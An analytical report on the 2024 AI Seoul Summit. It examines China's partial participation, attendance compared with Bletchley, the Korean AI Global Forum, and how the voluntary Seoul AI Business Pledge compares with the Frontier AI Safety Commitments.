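China is the only government on the official participants list that did not sign the Ministerial Statement. It also signed neither of the leaders' texts, because it did not take part in their session. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* mentioned China's absence from the ministers' agreement in its first sentence.

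### China and the two circles of participants

The online session was for leaders from allied or friendly countries, while the ministers' meeting in Seoul included a wider group. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting. Michigan Public's *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024), an Associated Press story, reported that China did not plan to take part in the virtual summit, but Nam states that China was not invited to it.

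Britain had made a similar distinction at Bletchley, though less openly. China took part on the first day. The Japan Times (2023) reported that on the second day, when Sunak met a smaller group, Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants, and no Chinese official appeared in the group photograph. Britain declined to explain the absence, but China's science ministry then said that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting that day. CSIS writes that the leaders' session in Seoul brought together the same governments as the first summit, but this is true only of the smaller second-day group.

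Belfield (2024) argues for the arrangement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He describes the summits as having "twin tracks", a larger one with many countries, including China, and a smaller one for US allies. The larger track brings in China, one of the main countries developing AI, and lets governments that distrust each other share evidence and develop a common view of the risks. The smaller track lets allies reach more detailed agreements than they might if China took part.

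British officials had invited China for a similar reason. Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). Computer Weekly reported that many who attended Bletchley came to value China's presence at a time of rising tension between China and Western governments.

The Statement of Intent is the best evidence for Belfield's view. Governments need to trust each other to share information about the capabilities and weaknesses of their companies' models, and it is hard to imagine the United States making that offer to China in 2024. Chinese officials, academics, civil society groups and companies still came to Seoul in person, and China joined the ministers' discussions on safety, according to the UK government. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, was among the 16 that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

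But the smaller group did not produce the more detailed text on every subject. A Korean official had told Nam to expect "noticeable progress" beyond Bletchley in defining the risks, but the leaders' declaration does not define them. The passages on weapons and loss of oversight are in the Ministerial Statement, which India, Saudi Arabia and Rwanda also signed. The leaders also did not use China's absence from their session to take on the hardest security questions. Critics told The Washington Times that the summit had not properly addressed the use of AI as a weapon in the contest between democracies and authoritarian states.

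The arrangement also had a drawback, in that others set the programme before China could join it. At Bletchley, the wider group agreed on its declaration before the smaller group met. The Seoul hosts reversed the order, so the leaders announced three goals for the whole series the night before the Chinese delegation sat down at KIST. The ministers' statement then built on those goals.

It is uncertain how far this exclusion explains why China did not sign. The British release gives no reason, and adds only that Britain looked forward to "continued engagement". Britain had also left China out of the smaller group at Bletchley, yet China endorsed that summit's declaration, so exclusion alone is a weak explanation. The order of the meetings may have made the exclusion matter more in Seoul, or Beijing may have objected to something in the text, such as the plan to set risk thresholds.

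Ritchie and colleagues write that China "refrained from signing" the Seoul Declaration, which wrongly suggests that it could have signed. The document China refused was the Ministerial Statement. They also note that China later signed the Paris summit's declaration, so its refusal in Seoul did not end its participation in the series.

China was not in the leaders' session, and neither were India or the participants from Africa and the Middle East, who joined only the ministers' meeting. The eleven signatories of the leaders' declaration, all representing wealthy countries or the EU, promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" because AI would affect all states.

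### What meeting online saved and what it lost

A video call suited the leaders' session because they had to approve two finished texts and hear short reports. Few would have flown to Seoul for 90 minutes of that at an event they knew as a "mini summit". The call also made limited participation easy. Kishida could not join at the scheduled time but could still put Japan's position on record. If the session had been in person, he would probably have had to send someone else.

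Meeting online also diminished the summit. The Asia Business Daily expected a smaller event than Bletchley because this one was virtual and a full in-person summit in France was due to follow. The larger loss was the chance for leaders to talk privately outside the formal session, test ideas on one another, or ask for explanations of positions that their officials could not settle. The Japanese and Canadian accounts of the call report what Kishida and Trudeau said but mention no exchange with another leader.

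Newsday reported that Guterres, speaking by video, said the world could not "sleepwalk into a dystopian future" in which a few people, or algorithms nobody understands, controlled AI. The Washington Times reported that he also warned of lethal autonomous weapons. The Seoul Declaration mentions neither those weapons nor the concentration of power, and the programme left the leaders no time to discuss them. Meeting in person might not have achieved more, since officials had already fixed the text, but the leaders could at least have discussed his warnings over dinner or in a corridor.

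The ministers' day provided some of this contact. While in Seoul, Nishida met Stefan Schnorr, the German state secretary, to discuss the G7's work on AI and the results of the summit. A summit gives officials from many countries a reason to be free on the same afternoon, though these two could have arranged a call instead. The in-person day was also the only one open to China, so any face-to-face talks with the Chinese delegation had to be held by ministers and officials, who had less authority than leaders to settle a disagreement.

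## Attendance and attention compared with Bletchley

Far fewer organizations took part in the Seoul summit than in the Bletchley one. Counting the hosts, the British government's participant lists include 121 governments and organizations for Bletchley and 50 for Seoul. The number of governments fell by less than a third, but the number of universities and civil society groups fell by four-fifths.

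Journalists had predicted a poor turnout since April. Most of the governments that dropped out after Bletchley still signed the Ministerial Statement on severe risks, so the lists give only weak support to some journalists' view that a poor turnout was a sign that governments were losing interest in AI safety.

### The two official lists

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the confirmed attendees for Bletchley but omits the host, Britain, which the table below adds. The government's list for Seoul includes both hosts.

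| | Bletchley | Seoul | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| Multilateral organizations | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 9 | 6 |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 | 14 |

The last column counts Google and Google DeepMind as one because they had separate entries in 2023 but shared one in 2024. It leaves out the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research center listed as an academic body for Bletchley and as a company for Seoul.

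Every government at Seoul had also been on the Bletchley list. Eight governments on that list were absent from Seoul: Brazil, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. Rwanda was therefore the only African government, and there were none from Latin America, although the hosts had made inclusivity one of their three goals. Four multilateral bodies were also absent: the Council of Europe, UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the Global Partnership on AI. The European Commission, the OECD and the UN remained.

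Most developers of the most advanced models returned. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI are on both lists. The 25 companies that did not return were more varied, and included Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which work on openly available models; Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior; the defense companies Palantir and Helsing; and the Chinese company Alibaba. The chip designers Nvidia, Arm and Graphcore were also absent, so the ministers discussed AI's demand for electricity without Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that use it. The Korean companies LG AI Research and SK Telecom were new, as was G42, from Abu Dhabi.

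The academic and civil society list changed most. The six organisations that returned were the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body on AI and society), the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and Mila (a Canadian AI institute). Two Korean universities and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence joined them.

The loss of British guests accounts for only about a third of this fall. Thirteen of the 46 organizations at Bletchley were British, including the Royal Society and three parts of the University of Oxford listed separately, and only one of the thirteen attended the Seoul summit. A host can easily invite people from nearby. But Stanford, Berkeley, RAND and the Brookings Institution were also absent from Seoul, as were the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, two American groups known for criticizing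 the harm that AI already does.

The lists are an imperfect measure of attendance. British officials last updated the Bletchley list on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened, so it shows who was expected and may include people who never arrived. They last updated the Seoul list on 13 June 2024, three weeks after that summit closed.

The lists also count organizations rather than people. MSIT put attendance at the Bletchley ministers' meeting at 140. The closest figure for Seoul comes from The Asia Business Daily, which counted 21 delegations and 22 people from outside government at the ministers' session. The newspaper did not give the delegations' sizes, so the two totals are not comparable.

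The lists also don't show how senior the representatives were. Japan and Germany sent officials below full minister to Seoul, and Switzerland planned to send an ambassador. The EU sent European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen to Bletchley, but Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, spoke for it in the online session six months later.

The Seoul list does not separate online participants from those who traveled. Italy is listed the same way as Korea, although the Italian prime minister only sent a video message. The list includes 27 companies and other non-government bodies, but only 22 people from outside government were at the ministers' session, so some of these bodies presumably took part only in the video call. The list also omits Eric Schmidt's foundation, which he represented at the leaders' session, and Zhipu AI, the Chinese company that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety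 Commitments.

### Why the totals for Seoul differ

Official documents and news reports give totals ranging from 19 to 30 countries for the ministers' meeting. Most of the difference comes from confusing the countries that were invited, those that attended and those that signed.

The highest figure is in the official programme, where the UK government wrote that the ministers' session included representatives of the 30 countries taking part in Bengio's scientific report. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a list of the report's advisory panel, names these countries and describes them as the 30 nations "invited to the UK AI Safety Summit". According to CSIS, the Seoul hosts followed the same invitation list, so they probably invited 30 countries, counting themselves.

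Twenty countries took part in some form. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications names 19 at the ministers' session, which is every country on the British list except Italy. Those 19, the European Commission and the UN make up the 21 delegations that The Asia Business Daily counted.

Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the Ministerial Statement. The Asia Business Daily's headline described this as the "participation of 28 countries", which counts the EU as a country and every signatory as a participant. The mistake is easy to make because, in the preamble to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the ministers of all 27 countries state their position "based on the discussion" at the session, although eight of those countries appear on neither list of participants.

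Nineteen countries took part in the summit and signed the statement. China took part but did not sign, and eight countries signed without taking part. Brazil and Ireland did neither, which brings the total to 30 countries.

Velasco and colleagues, however, write in their memo on the future of the series that Seoul brought together "the same 28 participants" as Bletchley and that all 28 joined the ministerial day. They count 27 countries and the EU, leaving out Britain as the host. Eight of the 27 are missing from the British list for Seoul, so the statement can be true only of invitations. The error matters because the memo is meant to help governments design later summits, and a reader could conclude from it that a smaller meeting between full summits draws as many governments as a full one.

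Bletchley had a similar, smaller mismatch. New Zealand is on the list of confirmed attendees but did not sign the Bletchley Declaration, while Chile signed it but is not on the list. The summit's "28 countries" are therefore a slightly different group depending on whether one counts attendees or signatories.

### What Reuters reported in April

Reuters was the first to report the poor turnout. On 29 April 2024, in an analysis that Daily Sabah ran, it cited people familiar with the matter in reporting that "far fewer leaders and ministers" were set to attend. It also contacted some of the invitees, whose answers can now be compared with the actual attendance.

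| Invitee | Answer in April | In May |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Would not attend | Joined both sessions |
| Netherlands | Would not attend | Absent, but signed the Ministerial Statement |
| European Union | Possible, but without Margrethe Vestager, Thierry Breton or Věra Jourová | Jourová joined the leaders' session; the Commission joined the ministers' session |
| Brazil | Undecided, because it was hosting a G20 event that week | Absent, and did not sign |
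| United States | Would send representatives, but did not name them | Joined both sessions |
| Switzerland | Would send an ambassador, Benedikt Wechsler | Joined the ministers' session |
| Google DeepMind | Welcomed the summit but would not confirm attendance | Joined both sessions |
| Mozilla | Would not attend, because it was focusing on Paris | Not on the list |

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had also declined to attend. He told Reuters that an injury made it difficult for him to fly.

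Reuters was right about the overall trend but wrong about Canada, the most prominent refusal on its list. Justin Trudeau spoke in the leaders' session, and the Japanese ministry lists Canada among the next day's participants. Canada may have changed its plans in the three weeks between the report and the summit. Or its spokesperson may have meant only that no minister would fly to Seoul, which would also explain why Jourová was "not attending" in April but joined the video call in May. Reuters did not separate the online day from the in-person one, although who could attend depended on the format.

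Other publications repeated the reports of refusals. On the eve of the summit, UKTN (2024) ran a guest article that predicted a "notably more muted affair" and mentioned rumors of ministers dropping out. Its author cited Reuters on Canada, the Netherlands and the EU's regulators, and concluded that many of the people writing the rules for AI had taken their "collective foot off the gas". Fast Company Middle East's *The global AI safety movement is already dead* also gave Canada and the Netherlands as its examples of countries staying away. In Korea, The Asia Business Daily repeated the news about Hinton and Mozilla. Much of the pessimism before the summit therefore came from reports of the same few refusals, and one of those reports was mistaken.

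The drop in attention is harder to measure. CSIS judged that news coverage was "a bit lower" than for Bletchley, but gave no figures. Bletchley also drew attention for reasons that had little to do with policy. Elon Musk talked with Sunak on stage in London on the evening Bletchley closed, and Fast Company Middle East suggested that the British government had promoted the event heavily to give an embattled prime minister a legacy. In Seoul, Musk was one of more than twenty people on a video call. On the second day of the Seoul summit, Sunak called a general election, which gave the British press a much bigger story.

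### Company lawyers and missing civil society groups

The sharpest complaint about attendance came after the summit from Mia Leslie, a researcher at the Institute for the Future of Work in London. In *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* (2024), Leslie wrote that companies had sent legal representatives instead of chief executives and that civil society had "minimal representation". Leslie wrote this after a London discussion of the summit and does not mention being in Seoul.

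The heads of six companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, took part in the leaders' session, so it is wrong to say that companies sent less senior people to the summit as a whole. That could still be true of the ministers' session, for which neither the British nor the Japanese list gives the names or job titles of company representatives. If so, the companies sent their most senior people to the 90-minute virtual session and others to the one held in person. This is understandable, but it would have affected the discussion, because a company lawyer can explain what the company has promised but usually has less freedom than a chief executive to promise more.

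The attendance lists support the complaint about civil society. Four of the nine civil society bodies at Seoul are universities or research institutes, leaving five that could speak for anyone outside research, government and business. One of the five was the Ada Lovelace Institute. Matt Davies, who leads its work on British policy, told Computer Weekly for its *AI Seoul Summit review* that the shortage of civil society groups and trade unions had been a big criticism of Bletchley and had "not necessarily been remedied". That was an understatement, since the number of civil society groups had fallen and neither summit's list includes a trade union.

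Other critics objected to the balance among those who did attend. Eleanor Lightbody, chief executive of the British legal AI company Luminance, wanted more startups in the discussions. She said that large developers could adapt to new regulation more easily than small ones, and that they could not be expected to assess their own work. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, which campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, asked for workers and affected communities to be heard. He argued that large technology companies already shape academic research through their funding and control of computing power, so inviting more academics would not by itself bring in independent views.

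The hosts gave companies twice as many places as academia and civil society together, whereas at Bletchley companies had been slightly outnumbered. The ministers may have had too little time to hear 46 such groups, but that does not explain why companies received a larger share of the places.

### Why fewer came

Fast Company Middle East called the shorter guest list a sign that a united global movement for AI safety had died before it started. Igor Szpotakowski, who studies AI law at Newcastle University, told the magazine that other leaders apparently did not consider the British and Korean governments influential enough to draw them to such a discussion. He also said that political tensions had made AI regulation more regional, so nobody should expect a breakthrough from a global summit.

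Other evidence pointed to a change in mood. Reuters wrote that attention had moved from AI's threat to humanity's existence to its need for data and electricity. Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Reuters that policymakers had taken up further concerns, such as market concentration. Semafor quoted a commentator who thought that many of AI's former skeptics had become more optimistic and that innovation was now seen as the best way to make AI safer. In the week before the summit, OpenAI's chief scientist and other members of the team responsible for keeping extremely powerful AI safe had left the company, which then disbanded the team.

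This shows that the debate had changed, but not that the change lowered attendance in Seoul. Of the eight governments that dropped out after Bletchley, six signed the Ministerial Statement. Signing a non-binding text commits a government to little, so this is only moderate evidence of interest. Still, a government that had lost interest could have skipped the statement too, as Brazil and Ireland did. Ireland may have thought the EU's signature was enough, though France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain signed separately.

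Fast Company Middle East also published its verdict before the summit began. Szpotakowski expected "no major announcements from political leaders or companies", but on the first day the leaders adopted a declaration and 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The magazine cited an open letter in *Science* in which 25 leading AI experts warned that the world was doing too little about AI safety. Philip Torr, an Oxford professor who co-wrote the letter, wanted governments to move from "vague proposals to concrete commitments". The letter is a good argument that governments were moving too slowly, but little evidence that experts had lost interest.

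The newsletter article *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* draws the opposite conclusion from the same meeting. It argues that Bletchley could have been a one-off, so a second summit taking place at all is a sign that governments and companies want at least a say in the discussions. This is also weak evidence, because Korea had agreed to host before Bletchley ended, and cancelling would have embarrassed both hosts. The number of governments that came is a better measure of interest, and by that measure interest had fallen, though not collapsed.

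CSIS took more seriously the criticism that the hosts had diluted the summit's purpose by adding innovation and inclusivity. A government that already discusses AI at the G7, the OECD and the UN has less reason to send a minister to another meeting with a similar agenda, but none of the invitees who explained their decisions to Reuters gave this reason. Some people outside government preferred the wider agenda. According to Leslie, many speakers in London welcomed the removal of "safety" from the summit's title because it allowed more specific discussion of known harms. Cantwell-Corn considered this the summit's main achievement.

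The figures do not fit this explanation well either. If a narrow focus on safety had been the attraction, groups that work on present harms should have been the most likely to come to Seoul, but several of them did not return. The Paris summit had an even wider agenda, and Velasco and colleagues expected it to draw more than 90 countries. It is also doubtful that the hosts had diluted the subject much. Ima Bello, the Future of Life Institute's representative at the summits, told Computer Weekly that the summits were the only international forum where AI safety dominated the agenda. The criticism may be right about the direction of the series even if it does not explain who came to Seoul.

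The late announcement probably reduced attendance somewhat. AI News (2024) reported the dates on 12 April, less than six weeks before the summit, which left governments little time to find a minister who could travel to Seoul. Only Brazil publicly cited a scheduling conflict, with its own G20 event, and that does not explain why it also declined to sign a text that eight other absent governments signed. For most of the others, short notice is a plausible but unconfirmed reason for their absence.

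The best-supported explanation is that invitees treated Seoul as the "mini summit" the organizers had announced. Linda Griffin, who handles public policy at Mozilla, said the company had no specific reason for its absence but was concentrating on Paris. "Nothing will ever live up to a first gathering of its kind," she told Reuters. The Asia Business Daily had predicted a smaller event for much the same reason, and CSIS thought lower attendance was to be expected. The attendance lists also fit this explanation. The leaders, who only had to join a call, mostly took part, while attendance fell more among those who had to travel and could wait for Paris.

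The hosts had invited about 30 governments, so they did not plan for only 20. The smaller turnout resulted from how they had described the meeting. They probably did invite far fewer civil society groups than had attended Bletchley, though they did not publish a list of those invited. Some groups may have declined, as Mozilla did, but refusals alone could hardly explain the fall from 46 bodies to nine unless nearly all of them had turned down a free seat.

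## The AI Global Forum and the companies' pledges

The Korean government held the AI Global Forum as a side event on the day of the ministers' session. It began with a high-level roundtable of about 70 officials, executives and academics. In the afternoon, experts held sessions that the organizers planned to stream to the public on YouTube, according to The Asia Business Daily.

Fourteen companies announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge at the forum, one day after 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Eight companies signed both, but only the Commitments required them to produce anything by a set date.

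### Why Korea wanted its own event

Yoon announced the forum before the Bletchley summit. In his September 2023 speech to the General Assembly, published by the United Nations, he said Korea would host a "Global AI Forum" to support the creation of an international organization under the UN. In November, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon warns that disinformation can threaten freedom at AI Safety Summit* (2023) still described the forum, which would help launch the UN body, as separate from the mini virtual summit.

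By April 2024, the government had scheduled the forum for the second day of the summit and described its purpose more loosely. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-UK Joint 'AI Seoul Summit' to be Held from Next Month*, the presidential office hoped the two events would become a platform for "building a new AI global governance".

Cho Tae-yul, the foreign minister, gave the fullest explanation in his opening remarks. He argued that governments had started so many AI initiatives that they risked creating a patchwork of regulations, which would make compliance harder for companies and leave people unsure how the law protected their rights. He wanted governments to coordinate these efforts, and offered the forum as a "multi-stakeholder platform" where they could discuss AI with companies and experts. He mentioned the UN only as one of several bodies to which Korea contributed, and did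 not mention the plan for a new UN organization, which had been the forum's original purpose.

Korea itself contributed to the crowding that Cho described. In the same speech he listed the Summit for Democracy, which Korea had co-hosted in March with AI as a main subject, and a summit on military AI that it would host in September. With the AI Seoul Summit and the forum, that made four international events in about six months.

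Cho also said that Korea, as a leading producer of AI software and hardware, was well placed to help write the rules. This probably explains why Korea wanted its own event better than coordination does. Korea could choose the speakers and subjects at the forum, unlike at the co-hosted summit. The forum also gave a larger role to the foreign ministry, which CSIS names as the organizer.

### What the participants discussed

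Prime Minister Han Duck-soo opened the forum. He made a commercial case for safety, calling it "a crucial factor determining sustainability in the global market", according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*.

The roundtable had sessions on innovation, safety and inclusion. *‘AI Seoul Summit’ and ‘AI Global Forum’ concluded* (2024), which relays the two Korean ministries' closing announcement, names Donelan, ministers from France and Singapore, an American technology envoy and the head of Korea's data protection authority among the participants. Some of them proposed making third-party testing of frontier AI a standard institution and creating an international system for reporting on the safety of advanced models. Others wanted common standards that did not stifle competition. The safety panel discussed problems ranging from privacy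 breaches and job market disruption to existential threats from advanced AI, according to LG (2024), whose chief AI scientist was a panelist.

The keynote speakers were more interested in what people could do with AI. Marc Raibert, founder of the robotics company Boston Dynamics, predicted that robots would help elderly and disabled people at home. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, played music he had made with AI. Ng said governments should regulate applications, such as medical devices and political deepfakes, but not the underlying technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*. His advice conflicted with the approach of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies had promised the day before to assess the models themselves, however customers used them. Ng's newsletter article, *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, reports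 that discussions at the forum covered promoting innovation at least as much as "mitigating hypothetical risks".

The first expert session was about digital rights. Kang Do-hyun, a vice minister of science, presented Korea's Digital Bill of Rights and the 20 policy tasks that the government had published the previous day to carry it out. The Asia Business Daily's *Global AI Experts Unite* reports that a Polish official worried about teenagers who spent more than six hours a day on their phones, and called for watermarks on AI-generated content. Ha Jung-woo of Naver Cloud described how his company obtained users' consent before using their data to improve its models. These subjects had little to do with the severe risks that ministers discussed at the same site that afternoon.

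### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

Lee Jong-ho, the science minister, announced the pledge with company representatives and called it voluntary. "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) reproduces the text. In the preamble, the companies affirm the summit's three values of safety, innovation and inclusivity. They also recognize the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, a UN resolution on AI and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and promise to develop AI "in line with these initiatives". It would be hard to use that phrase to hold a company that signed only the pledge to the deadline in the Commitments.

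The rest of the pledge has three headings, one for each value.

Under "Ensuring responsible development and use of AI", the companies promise to set up internal policies for managing risk. They will look for vulnerabilities, use the results of their own evaluations when developing models, and monitor and respond to safety incidents. They will also consider, "where appropriate", the results of outside evaluations, such as those by an AI safety institute. They promise to cooperate on international standards and on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They will also work towards watermarks or similar methods that let users identify AI-generated content.

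Under "Pursuing sustainable development and innovation in AI", the companies promise to keep investing in advanced models and to work with small companies and startups, perhaps through joint projects, innovation funds or technical advice. They also want to bring AI into traditional industries and train more specialists. Most of this, especially investing in their own products, is what technology companies would do anyway.

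Under "Ensuring the equitable benefits of AI for all", the companies support governments' efforts to widen access to computing power and data. They promise to help research labs and universities, to create opportunities for developing countries, and to launch services that make life easier for socially vulnerable groups.

The companies write "we commit" or a close variant 13 times but never give a date, an amount of money or a target. The Jakarta Post's *Leading AI firms pledge 'responsible' tech development* (2024), an AFP story, pointed out that the pledge gave no details of how the companies would help vulnerable people. The reference to safety institutes was premature for the Korean signatories, because the institute Yoon had promised did not exist yet. Lee announced only later that day that it would open at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, according to Daum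 News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, contains the full text that the companies agreed with the British and Korean governments. The text mainly requires each company to publish, before the French summit, a safety framework focused on severe risks. Eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three "outcomes", set out what each company should do and explain.

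The first outcome, set out in five paragraphs, is that companies manage the risks of their frontier models. A company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives examples. It then describes how it will keep risk below those thresholds, such as by changing the model's behavior or protecting its weights (the numbers learned in training) from theft, and decides in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", if no measure can bring the risk back down, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all. Finally, the company promises to keep improving these methods.

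The other two outcomes concern accountability and transparency. Companies promise to assign staff and resources to the work, report publicly on how they are carrying it out, and explain how outsiders help assess the risks. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should still share it with trusted parties such as their home governments.

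The promise to stop was the strongest part of the text, and Yoshua Bengio welcomed it in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them, which weakens the promise. Governments contribute only "as appropriate", and companies are asked to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". A company could therefore set its thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them, although it would have to do so in public, where others could criticize the choice. Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, expected the Commitments to help people judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

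### The two texts compared

| | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul AI Business Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Frontier AI only | AI in general, with no definition |
| Assessing risk | Before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Throughout the life cycle, where appropriate |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | None |
| If the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | No rule |
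| Outside evaluation | Consider the results as appropriate, and explain outsiders' role | Consider the results where appropriate |
| Safety incidents | No explicit duty to respond | Monitor and respond |
| AI-generated content | Develop and deploy ways to identify audio and visual content | Work towards methods such as watermarking, where appropriate |
| Startups, training and access to AI | Only a general promise to help with the world's greatest challenges | Two of the three headings |
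| Publication | A safety framework before the French summit | None |
| Outside checks | No inspector or penalty, but the frameworks are public | No inspector, penalty or report |

The Commitments are more specific on nearly every subject the two texts share. In Tuesday's Commitments, for example, the companies promised to develop and deploy a labelling mechanism, while in Wednesday's pledge they promised only to work towards one. The pledge goes further on safety incidents, which its signatories promise to monitor and respond to. It also covers the ordinary AI products that most people use, which the Commitments leave out.

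Neither text is binding, and Bengio said the Commitments would have to be accompanied by regulation. There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release had not yet given the British institute that access. The magazine asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough and when the ministry would push for mandatory ones. The ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

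Still, outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework by a given date. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, keeps a public list of such companies in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nobody could compile a similar list for the pledge, because its signatories did not promise to publish anything.

### Who signed which

| | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both (8) | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics |
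| Commitments only (8) | Amazon, G42, Inflection AI, Meta, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI |
| Pledge only (6) | Adobe, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Salesforce, SK Telecom |

Eight of the pledge's 14 signatories were foreign, but it was much less international than the Commitments. Seven of the eight were American and the other, Cohere, is Canadian, whereas companies from France, China and the United Arab Emirates had signed the Commitments. Amazon did not sign the pledge, although a policy manager from its Korean cloud business spoke at the forum that afternoon and praised the Digital Bill of Rights.

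Four of the six Korean signatories signed only the weaker pledge. One reason may be that the Commitments apply only to frontier models, and a telecoms company such as KT could reasonably say it had none. But Naver and Samsung signed both, so Korean companies did not have to be leading the field to sign the Commitments. The organizers did not explain why LG AI Research, which develops its own large models, signed only the pledge.

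Both lists grew slightly. Cisco joined the pledge on 13 August 2024. According to MLex (2025), Nvidia, the American startup Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Commitments in February 2025, just before the Paris summit, bringing the total number of signatories to 20. None of these five companies signed both the pledge and the Commitments.

### What the Korean signatories did next

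The pledge has no reporting procedure and assigns no one to follow it up. The only evidence of its effects is therefore what individual companies did, and little of that can be traced to the pledge.

Naver did the most, releasing a first version of its AI Safety Framework in June 2024. *책임 있는 AI를 위한 기업의 노력과 시사점* (장, 노 and colleagues, 2024), a report for Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, describes the framework. To guard against losing control of AI, Naver evaluates its most capable systems every three months, and again whenever it judges that their abilities have grown sixfold. To prevent misuse, it classifies systems by whether their purpose is general or specialized and whether their need for safeguards is low or high. It releases a general-purpose system with a low need for safeguards and monitors it afterwards, but withholds one with a high need until it has reduced the risk.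 It releases a specialized system only to qualified users if the need is low, and to nobody if the need is high.

The Commitments called for this kind of document, so they are a likelier reason for it than the pledge, which Naver also signed. But they are only part of the reason, because Naver had been hiring researchers to write a safety framework since February 2024. Samsung also signed both texts, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Naver and not Samsung among the twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025.

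LG AI Research and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, agreed to develop a free online course on AI ethics. They planned to present interim results at the Paris summit and open the course by the end of 2025, whereas the pledge had no such dates. They signed the agreement at the summit site on the afternoon of the forum. They had been working together since November 2023, so the pledge cannot have prompted the agreement.

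장 and colleagues found in October 2024 that large Korean companies were coordinating their AI policies across affiliates and classifying risks by task. But they also found that companies in Korea and abroad had fairness guidelines and had taken too few practical measures, which was a poor start for a pledge whose third heading is about sharing AI's benefits fairly.

The AI Basic Act, which Korea's National Assembly passed in December 2024, covers some of the same subjects as the pledge. It sets transparency, safety and accountability obligations for high-risk and generative AI, according to the entry for OECD's *AI 서울 정상회의*. Herald Business (2026) reports that the law took effect on 22 January 2026 and that companies have since been learning to apply its standards for labelling AI output. The government had been trying to pass such a law since before the summit, so the pledge did not lead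 to it, but the law made some of the companies' promises less important.

Kim (2026) reports in *Government, Platforms, and Global AI Companies Gather in One Place* that in July 2026 Kakao, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had all signed the pledge, joined the government and other companies in talks on a new self-regulatory framework for generative AI. They would have had less reason to start another arrangement if the pledge had given them one that worked.

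Two company representatives at the forum later helped to run Korean AI policy. Bae Kyung-hoon, who joined in the pledge as head of LG AI Research, became science minister. As minister, he opened a later Korean conference, described in the World Bank's *Korea Holds Inaugural APEC Digital AI Forum*. Ha Jung-woo, the Naver speaker, is the standing vice chair of the presidential council on AI strategy, according to Jie's *Korea's AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push* (2026). Their careers show close ties between Korea's AI companies and its government, but they don't show that the forum influenced either man's policies.

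### Wider participation or too many documents

The forum did bring in some people whom the summit had left out. Poland is not on the British list of governments at the summit, yet a Polish official spoke in the first expert session. UNESCO is not on that list either, although LG says UNESCO officials were in Seoul for the summit. Adobe, Kakao and KT are also missing from the list but signed the pledge. Anyone could watch the afternoon sessions online, whereas the summit was by invitation.

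However, the gain was modest. CSIS found that the forum and the summit had mostly the same participants. The speakers The Asia Business Daily quoted from the digital rights session came from governments, companies, an industry association and a university, and none represented a trade union or campaign group. The forum therefore did little to make up for the summit's shortage of civil society groups, although Cho described it as a multi-stakeholder platform.

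The drawback was that the pledge became the fifth document in two days, after the three government texts and the Commitments. Cho said afterwards that Korea had given the world's various AI initiatives "a unified direction", according to The Asia Business Daily. The pledge refers to several of those initiatives, but it also repeated, in vaguer terms, promises that eight of the companies had made the day before. AFP reported that companies had made the pledge "at a global summit", so readers could easily have mistaken it for one of the summit's main safety agreements.

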